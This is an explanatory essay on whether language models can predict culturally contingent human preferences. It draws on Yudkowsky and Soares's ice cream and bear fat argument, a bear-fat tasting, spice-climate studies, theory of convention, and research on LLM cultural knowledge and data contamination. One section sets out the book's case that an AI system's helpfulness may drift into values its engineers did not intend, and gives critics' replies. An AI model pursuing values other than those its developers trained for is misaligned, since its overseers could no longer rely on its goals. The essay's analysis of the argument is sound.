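# Can Language Models Predict Culturally Contingent Human Preferences They Were Never Told About?

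## The question and the ice cream argument

Culturally contingent preferences differ between societies and could have turned out otherwise given the same human biology. A taste for bear fat is one example. Settlers in nineteenth-century North America fried their food in the fat and preferred it to butter, according to ArcticToday's *Eating the white bear*, and an English visitor complained that everything tasted of bear. Few North Americans cook with it today. Human taste buds have hardly changed since then, but people grow up eating different foods.

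Suppose a computer program has been trained on an enormous library that never mentions what the settlers thought of bear fat, but does cover their farms, their hunting, the price of butter and what they ate at Christmas. Could the program predict that they preferred the bear fat? The same question applies to people who enjoy the burn of chili, refuse a nourishing food or find a certain chord ugly. Such programs now exist, and researchers have started to measure how well they make such predictions. The answer matters for value learning, the proposal that an AI system infer what people value from evidence and act on the result. An argument about ice cream, from the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, seems at first to be a reason to expect failure.

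### Language models and how to question them

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. After "the settlers fried their bread in", it might give "butter" a probability of 40 percent, "lard" 25 percent and "bear" 1 percent.

Those probabilities are computed from billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. In pretraining, engineers start with arbitrary values and run the model over trillions of words. At each step they score its prediction with a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so the penalty is much larger for a word rated at 1 in 100 than for one rated at 1 in 2. Then they shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, a procedure called gradient descent. According to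 SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare interpreting the finished numbers to trying to predict a child's personality from raw DNA. Nobody sets out to teach the model about taste at this stage, but pretraining favors learning what people like because it makes restaurant reviews, recipes and family quarrels easier to predict.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as if continuing a questionnaire. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers and then adjust it towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This can affect its predictions about groups. If raters dislike blunt generalisations about a nationality, for instance, the model may give blander answers than its pretraining would support.

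The knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text entered a model's training data. Experimenters find it useful because a survey run and published after that date cannot be in the data. However, a model with web search can read later text, so the experimenter has to switch search off. People may also have written about a preference for centuries before anyone surveyed it, which is one reason the claim that a model was "never told" about a preference needs its own tests.

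A researcher can simply ask the model how adults in Peru would rate a dish, on average, from 1 to 10. The researcher can also describe a person, such as a 40-year-old farmer in the highlands, tell the model to answer as that person would, and repeat this with hundreds of descriptions to simulate a survey. If the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, the researcher can instead read off the probability the model assigns to each rating. To test any of these predictions, the researcher compares them with what real people answered. The methods can disagree, since a model can state a sensible average and still produce simulated Peruvians who all give similar answers.

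### The aliens and the bear fat

Yudkowsky and Soares published their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its fourth chapter two alien observers, Klurl and Trapaucius, watch early humans on the savannah and try to work out what the descendants of these apes will want. Step by step, the reasoning about food goes like this:

1. Natural selection shaped human taste in a world where energy was worth a great deal, and it favoured people who sought out sugar and fat.
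2. Observers who understood this could infer the cravings. If they had studied evolution very closely they might even get as far as salt, which the body needs to keep its salinity steady, as the blogger Signore Galilei sets out in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point*.
3. Many possible foods are sweet, fatty and salty. Bear fat with honey and salt fits that description at least as well as ice cream does.
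4. So the aliens predict that humans will come to enjoy, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "raw bear fat covered with honey, sprinkled with salt flakes".
5. Humans fill their shops with ice cream instead. Some of them also go out of their way to buy sucralose, a sweetener with no calories at all.
6. Knowing what shaped a creature's tastes therefore does not tell an observer which particular things it will choose once it can make things its ancestors never met.

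Yudkowsky added the bear fat later. He used to argue from ice cream alone, because he thought nothing in the ancestral environment combined so much sugar, salt and fat. An online commenter pointed out that this was false. Ice cream is roughly 20 percent sugar and 10 percent fat. Honey is 82 percent sugar and animal fat is close to pure fat, so a mixture of equal parts is 41 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, and both ingredients were available in the Stone Age. Yudkowsky replied "Point conceded", and added that the analogy still held and had if anything become more meaningful. On this new account, ice cream's appeal depends on things like its being cold and not melted, and nothing obvious about ancestral life suggests that people would prefer cold food.

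He was right that the correction helps his argument. In the old version, modern food had more of what people evolved to seek, so an alien could have extrapolated the preference for it. In the corrected version, people prefer a food that has less of what they evolved to seek, which that extrapolation would not predict.

All of this concerns the species as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares bring in culture in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Humans form societies, argue about morals and pass on some ideas more than others, so the aliens would have to foresee both that such arguments would happen and how they would go. Their main example is the end of slavery, in which they think Christian universalism, the belief that one God made all human beings, played a real part. They suggest that this belief spread partly because it obliged Christians to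 send out missionaries. They would like to think that humanity would have reached the same outcome however its history had gone, but they doubt it. They describe cultural accidents as "layered on top of humanity's biological contingencies", and the two interact. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to each event, and its history would have drifted further from the human one with every step.

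Nobody can rerun the history of abolition without Christianity, so the example is only a plausible reading. The case is easier to make for food. Ice cream as a mass product needed dairy herds, cheap sugar and refrigeration, and an alien on the savannah would have seen none of these.

### A tasting

The argument leaves open whether the bear fat actually tastes bad. Signore Galilei, a blogger, noticed this, bought a jar of it, and served it with local honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. The only change to the aliens' recipe was using rendered fat instead of raw, for fear of parasites. The blogger reported the result in November 2025.

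About ten people came, and six filled in a survey asking them to rate out of 10 how much they enjoyed the snack and how much they enjoy ice cream. Their scores, with bear fat first, were 10 and 10, 9 and 10, 10 and 7, 7 and 9, 8 and 6, and 7 and 9. Both foods averaged 8.5. Three people scored ice cream higher, two scored the bear fat higher and one scored them equally. The host gave the bear fat a 6 or 7 and said it did not taste like a dessert but might make a good appetiser.

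With only six raters who differed this much, the result is compatible with a true average gap of about two points in either direction. The sample was also unusual, as Signore Galilei admitted, since it included only people who wanted to eat bear fat and stayed to fill in a form. They compared carefully prepared bear fat they had just tasted with whatever ice cream they remembered. Novelty may also have raised the bear fat's ratings. Yudkowsky first suspected that some of his admirers were set on proving him wrong, and he asked why nobody was selling bear fat if it was so good.

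One bias probably runs the other way, because a single spoonful would miss a liking that takes several tastings to develop. The essayist Gwern, who was at the tasting and liked the snack, had earlier described such a liking in *Trying Pemmican*, about a travel food of dried meat pounded with fat and sometimes honey or berries. His first pemmican bar did not impress him, but as he ate more he began looking forward to the next. He concluded that the taste takes several exposures to acquire, perhaps because the body has to connect the flavour with the effect of the fat.

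The tasting still weakens the argument somewhat. Predicting that people will enjoy a food if they try it is different from predicting that they will settle on it as their treat, and the aliens seem to have done respectably on the first prediction. Signore Galilei concluded, roughly, that the argument keeps some merit because ice cream is what people mass-produce, but that the aliens may have known a little more about humans than Yudkowsky allowed.

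The settlers are better evidence for the same point than the six bloggers. Bear fat was a common North American ingredient for centuries, as Atlas Obscura's *Why Bear Fat Makes for Better Baking* recounts. The chef Hank Shaw still bakes biscuits with it, and considers the autumn fat of a bear fed on nuts and berries as good as the finest pork lard. A society once ate something fairly close to what the aliens guessed, then stopped, and no change in human biology explains why.

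### Was ice cream so hard to guess?

Several readers of the post about the tasting thought that the aliens had not tried very hard. Bears are an impractical source of food for a large population because they are dangerous, breed slowly and do not live in herds. They also eat some animals, and each step up the food chain loses around nine-tenths of the energy. A cow can provide fat in its milk for years without being killed. On this view, a competent alien should need only five minutes' thought to switch from bear to livestock and from honey to plant sugar.

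The reader who pressed this hardest added two physiological points. First, large amounts of pure rendered fat make many people queasy, while cream goes down easily because its fat is already dispersed in water. Another commenter, however, said he had drunk 150 millilitres of olive oil many times and felt fine as long as he sipped it. Second, raw meat from a wild animal carries parasites, so some disgust at it is sensible. People lose that disgust where they trust the meat supply. Germans, for example, enjoy raw minced pork on bread.

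Others answered that explanations of this sort are easy to produce once the result is known. One asked the objector for an equivalent prediction about some part of the evolved world that the objector did not already know about. The objector replied, with some justification, that real aliens would observe humans as well as reason forward from the savannah. They would have watched humans domesticate wolves, and they could abduct a few people, feed them a bowl of fat and see what happens.

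A small mistake in the same exchange is better evidence on the hindsight problem than either side's general argument. The objector asked why people don't salt ice cream and immediately answered that it would melt. Someone else then mentioned that salt is a normal ingredient in fancy ice cream, so the objector had easily explained something that wasn't true.

Ease of mass production does not fully explain the preference for ice cream either. Pigs are easy to farm, and lard with honey and salt would be cheap to make, but ice cream outsells it everywhere. The difficulty of the aliens' prediction depends heavily on how specific it has to be. "Something sweet made with animal fat" seems guessable, and would cover milkshakes, gelato, frozen yogurt and, loosely, honey-baked ham. Even the objector granted that "ice cream, frozen and eaten with a spoon" was harder to predict.

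The objections are further limited for culturally contingent preferences, because digestion and parasites work in much the same way in all humans. Knowing about them helps an observer predict the judgments that all societies share, but it cannot explain why Germans eat raw pork and people in some neighbouring countries will not. To predict that difference, the observer needs to know whom people trust and what their parents fed them.

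### What the argument is for

Yudkowsky and Soares use the bear fat story to make an argument about AI. The humans in the story stand for an AI system and the aliens for its engineers, who know how they trained it and want to know what it will do when it is far more powerful. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the book's claim that "AI companies won't get what they trained for" in his Overcoming Bias review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* Soares made the same connection on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that a taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat well but, after some new technology, led them to Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of current AI systems to change in a similar way.

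Critics have mostly attacked the argument on that ground. Hanson thinks it proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. A reader objected that the book only denies that anyone can reliably predict details. Hanson replied in the comments at Overcoming Bias that this would not be enough to support the book's conclusion, because engineers who could predict the broad features of an AI's values could build AIs with broad features they liked. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the evolution comparison itself, because natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter of the network.

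Asking whether a language model can predict human preferences reverses the roles in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the AI now makes the predictions and humans have the strange tastes. A model could predict every food taboo and still follow none of them, since it can know a value without adopting it. Neither success nor failure at prediction would therefore settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

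### Outsiders, readers and members

The ice cream argument carries over only as a point about information. That point depends on which of three kinds of predictor is making the prediction.

Outsiders such as Klurl and Trapaucius know biology and perhaps ecology, but nothing about what people in a given society have said or done. They can predict that humans like sugar, fat and salt, and with luck a role for cattle, but they can't tell one human society from another.

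A reader can learn about taste from the written record, including cookbooks, court cases, travellers' complaints, advertisements, novels and arguments on the internet. Much of this evidence comes from text about other subjects. A shopping list shows what people bought, and an apology for serving a dish shows that somebody thought the guests would mind.

Members of a society grew up in it. They have eaten its food, watched their parents' faces as they ate, and been corrected when they got something wrong. They also have human bodies, which helps them predict other people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that people predict each other partly by using their own brains as a template, which is why they wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. In their example, an AI cannot work out what humans will find funny by checking what it finds funny itself, and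 has to build its model of people from scratch. A human traveller in a foreign country is a mixed case, having a human body but not a local upbringing.

The ice cream argument does not settle whether language models can predict such preferences. It relies on what the aliens cannot see, above all the course that human culture took, and a model's training text largely records that course. Quintin Pope made a related point about AI systems' own values in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope argued that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to work on, while modern AI systems are directly exposed to human values in training.

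The model's task may still be hard. Barnett and colleagues observe that a person raised where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably come to regard it as immoral too. That is surely correct, but the prediction is easy because whoever makes it already knows what the society thinks of interest. It is harder when nobody wrote down the society's view, or at least not in anything the model read. The model then has to infer that view from whatever else the text contains, such as the society's religion, its neighbours, how it treats debtors and what it thinks of merchants.

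The library would show that the settlers hunted bears, that a household with one cow would often have run short of butter, and that frontier families seldom threw food away. A reader could reasonably infer from this that they cooked with bear fat. It would be harder to infer that they preferred it even when they had butter, because necessity explains why people used a food but not necessarily whether they liked it. How often such inferences succeed depends on how closely a society's tastes are connected to its history and habits. If a taste were a pure accident, unconnected to anything else that anyone wrote about, the reader would have little more to go on than the aliens had.

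## What makes a preference culturally contingent

Most tastes fall somewhere between pure accident and inevitability. A culturally contingent preference can be anything from a pure accident to nearly inevitable. Researchers can check whether a preference differs between societies by asking people, but they cannot directly check whether it could have turned out otherwise, because each society has had only one history.

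Some differences between societies come partly from biology. Adults in northern Europe drink more fresh milk than adults in most of East Asia, partly because most northern European adults still produce the enzyme that digests milk sugar and most East Asian adults do not. To the extent that this genetic difference explains the gap in milk drinking, the gap is not culturally contingent.

A contingent preference need not be arbitrary. A preference is arbitrary only if the society could have settled on something else in the same circumstances and been no worse off. Norwegians care more about warm coats than Thais do. Biology does not fix this preference, since the same Norwegians would not care much about coats if they had been raised in Bangkok. But the Norwegian winter gives everyone there a good reason to want one. The distinction matters for prediction because anyone who knows Norway's weather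 can guess that Norwegians value warm coats.

Preferences can also differ because of individual taste. If one sister loves liquorice and the other can't stand it, their society does not explain the disagreement. Anthropologists use Cultural Consensus Theory to tell shared culture from a collection of personal opinions. A researcher asks everyone in a group the same questions, works out how often each pair of people agrees beyond what chance would produce, and looks for a single pattern behind the agreement. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives the usual rule that a group probably shares one culture if the strongest pattern (the largest eigenvalue of the table of agreements) is more than three times as large as the next one.

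The rule measures only agreement, which can be easy to produce. The same paper applied it to panels of four imagined residents for each of 20 countries, with one language model playing all four as they answered 310 moral dilemmas. The median ratio was about 23. Four characters played by one model will naturally agree a lot, so this ratio is not evidence that the countries' real residents agree. When *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applied the theory to real people's answers in the World Values Survey, it had to separate countries with one shared culture from countries with several.

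How finely to divide people into cultures is partly a choice. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) allows dog lovers from Albuquerque to count as a culture. If researchers kept dividing, each person would be a separate culture, and the distinction between culture and individual taste would disappear. Most surveys sample people by country, so in practice "society" usually means a country.

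### Driving on the left

The standard example of an arbitrary but stable preference is the side of the road people drive on. It comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which still shapes how philosophers discuss the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that a habit everyone shares is not necessarily a convention. Everyone eats and sleeps, but these habits aren't conventions because the human body requires them.

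Lewis thought of a convention as the solution to a coordination problem, a situation in which people do well by matching what others do. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. The two safe outcomes are equally good, and once everyone keeps left, no driver gains by switching alone. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 159*, a newspaper column on Lewis, describes a convention as "arbitrary in content, but not in function".

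A convention doesn't require an explicit agreement. David Hume, whose account Lewis built on, gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising to. The preference is conditional because each person wants to do what the others do. For example, an English driver who gets off the ferry in Calais starts keeping right within minutes and doesn't think the French are wrong to drive on that side.

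Knowing the country removes all uncertainty about which side of the road people drive on. Saha and colleagues quantify this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in the rest, so the entropy is 0.92 bits when the country is unnamed and 0 when it is named. If a taste were purely individual, naming the country would not reduce the uncertainty.

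Tastes in food fit Lewis's account only loosely. Someone raised on chili still likes it after moving to Oslo, and two neighbours can season their soup differently without causing each other problems. Upbringing, habit and what the shops sell mostly keep tastes stable. Still, food tastes can resemble the choice of which side of the road to drive on in two ways. Another choice might have worked as well, and the existing one tends to last.

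Arbitrariness alone also doesn't make a preference cultural. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, meaning arbitrary habits that coordinate past and future selves. Always keeping the keys in the same drawer would be one. Any other drawer would work too, as long as the person kept using it.

*Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor, 2020) argues that arbitrariness also comes in degrees, and proposes an information-theoretic measure of how far a society's solution to a problem could have been different. Entropy illustrates how such a measure behaves. If history could have produced either of two outcomes with equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit. With a hundred equally likely outcomes it is 6.6 bits, and with two outcomes at 99 and 1 percent it is only 0.08 bits. On O'Connor's view, most useful customs are also partly conventional, and most conventions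 are partly useful. Asking whether a taste is functional or arbitrary will therefore often be a mistake, because it can be both.

### Splitting a rating into parts

Surveys that compare societies typically ask many people to rate many items, such as foods or behaviours. Once researchers average the ratings within each society, they can split every average exactly into four parts:

rating = overall mean + item effect + society effect + item-by-society interaction

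The item effect is how far an item's average rating across all societies lies above or below the overall mean. The item effects make up the shared pattern. The society effect is how far a society's average rating across all items lies above or below the overall mean. The interaction is what remains, which reflects a society's particular liking or dislike for a particular item.

Here is an invented example. Two societies rate how appropriate two behaviours are, with positive numbers for appropriate and negative numbers for inappropriate.

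| | Chatting on a bus | Kissing on a bus | Society's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Society B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean for the behaviour | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The overall mean is 0.5. Chatting averages 1.5, so its item effect is +1, and kissing averages −0.5, so its item effect is −1. Both societies average 0.5, so both society effects are zero. The interaction is +0.5 for chatting in A and −0.5 for kissing in A, and the signs reverse in B. For example, A's rating of 2 for chatting is 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5.

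A predictor that uses only the overall mean and the item effects predicts 1.5 for chatting and −0.5 for kissing in both societies. It puts the behaviours in the right order in both A and B, so its within-society accuracy, meaning how well it predicts which behaviours one society rates higher than others, looks perfect. But because it predicts the same rating for kissing in both societies, it can't identify which is more tolerant of kissing. Its cross-cultural accuracy, meaning how well it predicts which societies rate a given behaviour higher, is zero.

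The predictor would also do well on a common summary statistic, the share of variance explained. The squared distances of the four ratings from the overall mean add up to 5, and the item effects account for 4 of that, or 80 percent. A researcher who reported only this figure could make the predictor seem well informed about both cultures when it has no information about either. The aliens on the savannah could at best have made predictions of this kind.

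The society effect is harder to interpret. Suppose a third society rates chatting 3 and kissing 0, one point above A on each. Its people may be more easygoing, or they may just tend to choose higher numbers on questionnaires. The interaction avoids most of that ambiguity because it compares items within the same society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a related quantity, each society's deviation from the average across 90 societies. Some of the most informative data may still be missing, because in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where the deviations would probably have been large, the survey left out the questions about kissing.

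The split describes variation but doesn't identify its causes. A large interaction can come from genes, as with milk, or from the weather, as with coats. A large item effect need not come from biology either. People in most countries now like ice cream, so a survey today would count much of that liking as part of the shared pattern, even though the liking depended on dairy herds and refrigeration. Researchers need some account of how a difference arose to tell whether it is contingent and whether it is arbitrary.

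### Why hot countries use more spice

Norwegian cooks use little spice and Thai cooks use a lot, but the difference may not be arbitrary. Billing and Sherman (1998), in *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices*, argued that it has a purpose, because many spices kill bacteria or slow their growth, and unrefrigerated meat spoils faster in the heat. People in hot places who enjoyed spicy food would then have fallen ill less often, lived longer and had more children. On this account, they ate spicy food for its taste, but had come to like the taste because the spices protected them.

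To test the idea, Billing and Sherman collected 4,578 meat recipes from 93 traditional cookbooks covering 36 countries and counted how often the recipes called for each of 43 spices. They compared the counts with each country's average temperature, leaving China and the United States out of the main comparison because each spans very different climates. Every recipe contained at least one spice in ten countries, including India, Thailand and Nigeria, while about a third of the recipes from Finland and Norway contained none.

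Across the other 34 countries, the share of recipes with any spice had a correlation of 0.74 with temperature (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The number of spices per recipe had a correlation of 0.57. Chili use rose especially steeply with temperature, while dill and parsley were more common in colder countries. Rainfall made no significant difference.

Other, more specific findings also fit the theory. Billing and Sherman searched the microbiology literature for tests of each spice on bacteria that spoil food. Use of the spices that inhibited at least three-quarters of the bacteria rose with temperature, but use of weaker ones showed no clear rise. Hot countries also had no more kinds of spice plant growing in them than cold ones, so their cooks were not simply using more spices because more grew locally. The Cornell researchers later found that vegetable dishes, which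 are less dangerous than meat dishes when they spoil, contained fewer spices in all 36 countries, according to Fiery Foods Central's *Why Cooks Spice Up Their Foods*.

If this is right, a taste that looks arbitrary follows from the climate, and a predictor could infer it from temperature. But garlic, onion, allspice and oregano each inhibited every bacterium they had been tested on, so a need to kill bacteria cannot explain why a cuisine relies on one of them and ignores another. Salting also preserves meat. The need to kill bacteria would therefore narrow the choice of seasoning but not determine it, as we would expect from O'Connor's argument.

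### Galton's problem

Countries are not independent cases, which is a problem for the spice correlations. Norway, Sweden and Denmark are all cold, and their cooking is also similar because they share a history and have exchanged recipes for centuries. Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia are all hot, and their cuisines also resemble one another. If one ancestral cuisine in the north happened to be plain and one in the south happened to be spicy, a researcher who counted every modern country separately would find a strong correlation between hot climates and spicy food, based on only two accidents. This is known as Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, and it affects almost every comparison between societies.

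With 34 independent countries, a correlation above about 0.34 would be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the 34 countries amounted to only eight separate histories, the threshold would be about 0.71. Billing and Sherman's correlation of 0.57 for spices per recipe is well above the first threshold but below the second, while their 0.74 is just above the second. Nobody knows the right number of histories, and eight is only an illustration.

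The side of the road people drive on has the same problem. A third of countries drive on the left, but India, Kenya and Australia do so because Britain ruled them. Counting each country separately would greatly exaggerate how many times the choice was made independently.

Billing and Sherman discussed Galton's problem. They tried keeping only countries from clearly separate language families, but too few remained for any statistics. They kept all 36, citing an argument that the problem works like noise and is more likely to hide real relationships than to create false ones. That defence is weak here because, although random noise tends to hide relationships, the overlap between neighbours that share both climate and cooking can easily create a false one.

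In 2021, Bromham, Skeels and colleagues revisited the question in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries*, using 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines, containing 93 spices. They adapted methods that evolutionary biologists use to account for relatedness between species, so that similar neighbouring cuisines did not count as independent evidence. Hot countries did have spicier food, but their proximity and shared ancestry accounted for the pattern, and temperature explained nothing further.

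They also tested the proposed cause more directly. Spice use rose with the risk of illness from food, but *Why do hot countries have spicy food?* reports that it also rose with mosquito-borne diseases and even deaths in car accidents. The link with car accidents is clearly not causal, so the link with foodborne illness may not be either. National income and life expectancy predicted spice use better than temperature or infection did, which suggests that spice use is one of many things that vary with poverty and poor health.

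Other predictions of the antimicrobial theory failed too. Vinegar and alcohol also act against microbes, but cooks in places with more infection did not use more of them. Meat dishes did contain more spices, as the earlier work had found, but they contained more ingredients of every sort, and their spiciness did not depend on the local level of foodborne illness. In *Spicy perfection isn’t to prevent infection*, a statement from the Australian National University, Bromham says the theory "doesn't hold up".

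The reanalysis is the stronger study because it uses about seven times as many recipes and takes shared descent seriously. It removes the best-known reason for thinking that climate determines how much spice people use, but it does not show that spice use is arbitrary. The link with poverty still needs explaining, and the team thinks it may be impossible to untangle causes from data like these.

Shared history between cultures is less of a problem for predicting preferences than for finding their causes. If neighbouring cuisines resemble each other because of shared history, someone who has read about Norwegian and Swedish food can guess Danish tastes reasonably well without any theory of why people use spice. Such guesses will fail where a society broke with its neighbours or its past. They are also a weak test of understanding, because a language model trained on Swedish cookbooks that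 predicts Danish tastes correctly may have done little more than copy. A harder test would withhold material about the whole region.

The choice of explanation also changes some predictions. Suppose British settlers with a taste for plain roast meat arrive in the Australian heat. If the antimicrobial theory is right, their descendants should drift towards spicier food even without neighbours who already eat it, whereas if descent matters more, they should keep eating plain roast meat for a long time.

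### Do language models know which topics vary?

To predict what people in Denmark prefer, it helps to be able to tell whether countries differ on the topic at all. Saha and colleagues call this ability variational awareness. A model that has it should be unsure which side people drive on when the question names no country, and much more certain when the question names Kenya. Such a model could still give the wrong side for Kenya.

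One test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to check whether naming a country in a question makes a model more certain of its answer. It used 25 questions about everyday customs in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, and compared the model's probabilities for each possible answer with and without the country. Naming the United States or India reduced the uncertainty on 48 percent of the questions, and naming Iran on only 24 percent. More often than not, naming the country did not make the model more certain. The paper presents the test as a demonstration, and the results are noisy because they rely on the probability of a single next word.

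*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a later, larger study from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, tested eight models on nine topics, including food, religion, holidays and currency. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the researchers asked each model the same question about each of 170 countries, recorded the probability it gave each answer on a list, and calculated how similar the answers were for every pair of countries.

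They then summarised the results for each topic with two numbers. The effective rank measures roughly how many distinct patterns of answers there are, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much countries share them. House numbers have few patterns, and nearly all countries share them. Currencies have many patterns with little overlap. Religion has few patterns, but countries form separate blocs around them. Food has many patterns with a lot of overlap, because countries eat the same staples and borrow from their neighbours while keeping local dishes.

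For a human comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions, five from each, ranked the nine topics by how much they expected the answers to vary between countries. They ranked convenience foods and house numbers among the least variable topics, and national dishes and currency among the most variable.

Models trained to follow instructions came closer to the human pattern than older ones did. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave much the same answers for every country on every topic. Beyond that, size helped little, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion-parameter one. All eight models got food wrong in the same way, giving national cuisines about as little overlap as national currencies have. The researchers conclude that the models have learned food as a set of stereotyped labels, one per country, without the regional links between cuisines.

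That conclusion is plausible, but the measure may exaggerate the fault. Pilaf, plov and pulao are closely related rice dishes with different names. A model could represent this relationship correctly and still score badly if the answer list treated each name as a separate dish. The human rankings also record only eighty people's expectations of how much food varies, rather than measuring the variation itself, and those people themselves placed national dishes towards the same end of the ranking as currency.

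A second experiment tested whether the measure had practical value. GPT-4o simulated users with the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to them over 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had scored well on the structure of cultural knowledge, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. Google's Gemma models did worse, despite good scores on older tests of cultural facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample and broadly agreed with the automatic judge about which models were better, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

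These results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, questioned in English. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and we can't tell from the study whether they make the same mistake about food. If they do, the mistake would especially hurt their predictions, because similarities between neighbouring cuisines are some of the best evidence about a cuisine that nobody has described.

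Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied datasets in which people from different cultures judge whether content is safe. They estimate that about 10 percent of the items are culturally sensitive, meaning that a panel without enough cultural variety would probably rate them safe by mistake. Language models could not reliably replace the human raters, but they helped identify items that people from more cultures should review.

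## What it means for a model never to have been told

Travellers, missionaries and tax collectors have described what people eat almost everywhere, and developers have trained modern language models on much of that writing. So the claim that a model predicted a taste it was never told about means little until the researcher specifies what was missing from the training text.

### What the text could leave out

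Finns eat a salty liquorice flavoured with ammonium chloride, which many foreigners find revolting. Suppose a survey asks Finns to rate it from 1 to 10, and the average, 7.4, appears nowhere in a model's training text. The text still contains many remarks from Finns abroad who miss it and from visitors who spat it out. A model that predicts 7.4 has turned these descriptions into a number, which takes some skill because people who write about a sweet are not a random sample of the people who eat it. But the model did not have to infer that Finns like salty liquorice, since that was already in its training text.

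If the training data never mentioned salty liquorice in Finland and included only related preferences, such as the Finnish liking for dark rye bread and for sweets flavoured with pine tar, a correct prediction would test whether the model can infer one taste from others in the same society. This is possible only to the extent that a society's tastes are related. The settlers and their bear fat are an example of this.

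The text could also contain nothing about Finnish food but plenty about food in Sweden, Norway and Denmark, where people eat salty liquorice too. This case tests whether the model can infer Finnish tastes from those of neighbouring countries, which happens to work for liquorice. But neighbours often have similar tastes because of their shared history (Galton's problem), so a correct guess would be weak evidence that the model understood Finnish tastes.

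Finally, the training text could end before the preference arises. A model trained only on text written up to 1930 would have to predict that Finns would one day drink vodka flavoured with salty liquorice. It might have plenty of text about Finland, including text about liquorice, so this tests whether the model can work out how tastes change.

It is usually impossible to check a model's training text directly, because the developers of the strongest models keep it private. Even when a developer publishes the text, a search for the Finnish word for the sweet would miss a short story in which a homesick student opens a parcel of black diamonds from Helsinki and cries. Researchers therefore rely on indirect methods.

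### Keeping the answers out

Contamination means that a model's training text contains the answers that researchers later ask it to predict. The usual precaution is to test the model on answers published after its knowledge cutoff. However, the cutoff a developer reports can differ from the effective one, even for modern models, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913*. Results also circulate in preprints, conference slides and press releases before a journal publishes them. Even an accurate cutoff helps little if the question is old, because pollsters repeat many questions for decades, and a model that gives the previous survey's answer will usually be close to the new one. Researchers can catch this by comparing the model with a rule that repeats the last published figure.

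Testing a model on unpublished data avoids the problem of training cutoff dates, because the model can't have trained on results that never left a researcher's computer. But published experiments may have already answered the same question, so the model could have learned the answer from them. The test is also hard to reuse, because other scientists will want to see the data, and developers may train later models on them once they are public.

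Researchers can also look for signs that a model has memorised a source. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. To test whether commercial models had memorised the books used for the benchmark, the team took 60 passages from 16 of them, each containing a name that no reader could work out, such as that of an obscure fictional character. They blanked out the names and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. In a multiple-choice version of the test, models that did better at guessing a book's names did no better on benchmark questions taken from that book (the correlation was −0.014).

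That is decent evidence against word-for-word memory, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the gist. A model could fail to produce any of the names in a Victorian household manual and still have learned, from that book or similar ones, that the author disapproved of garlic.

Researchers can also invent the things that people judge. Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, write two personality questionnaires. One drew on the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 then predicted the average answers and which answers would go together, and 600 people filled in the questionnaires. According to *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the predictions were highly accurate for both. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality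 questions* adds that GPT-4 could even make up personality traits from a Bosch oven manual.

The questionnaires were new, but much of their subject matter was not. One statement, from a questionnaire nobody had answered before, was about often suspecting other people's motives. People have written about suspicion for thousands of years, and the DSM-5 describes which traits tend to occur together. Monsa expects weaker results in other languages and cultures, because developers train these models mostly on English text from Western countries. To test predictions about taste, a researcher might invent a dish, such as pickled herring in cardamom jelly, but this would be a harder test only if people's opinions of the dish didn't follow from their opinions of herring and jelly.

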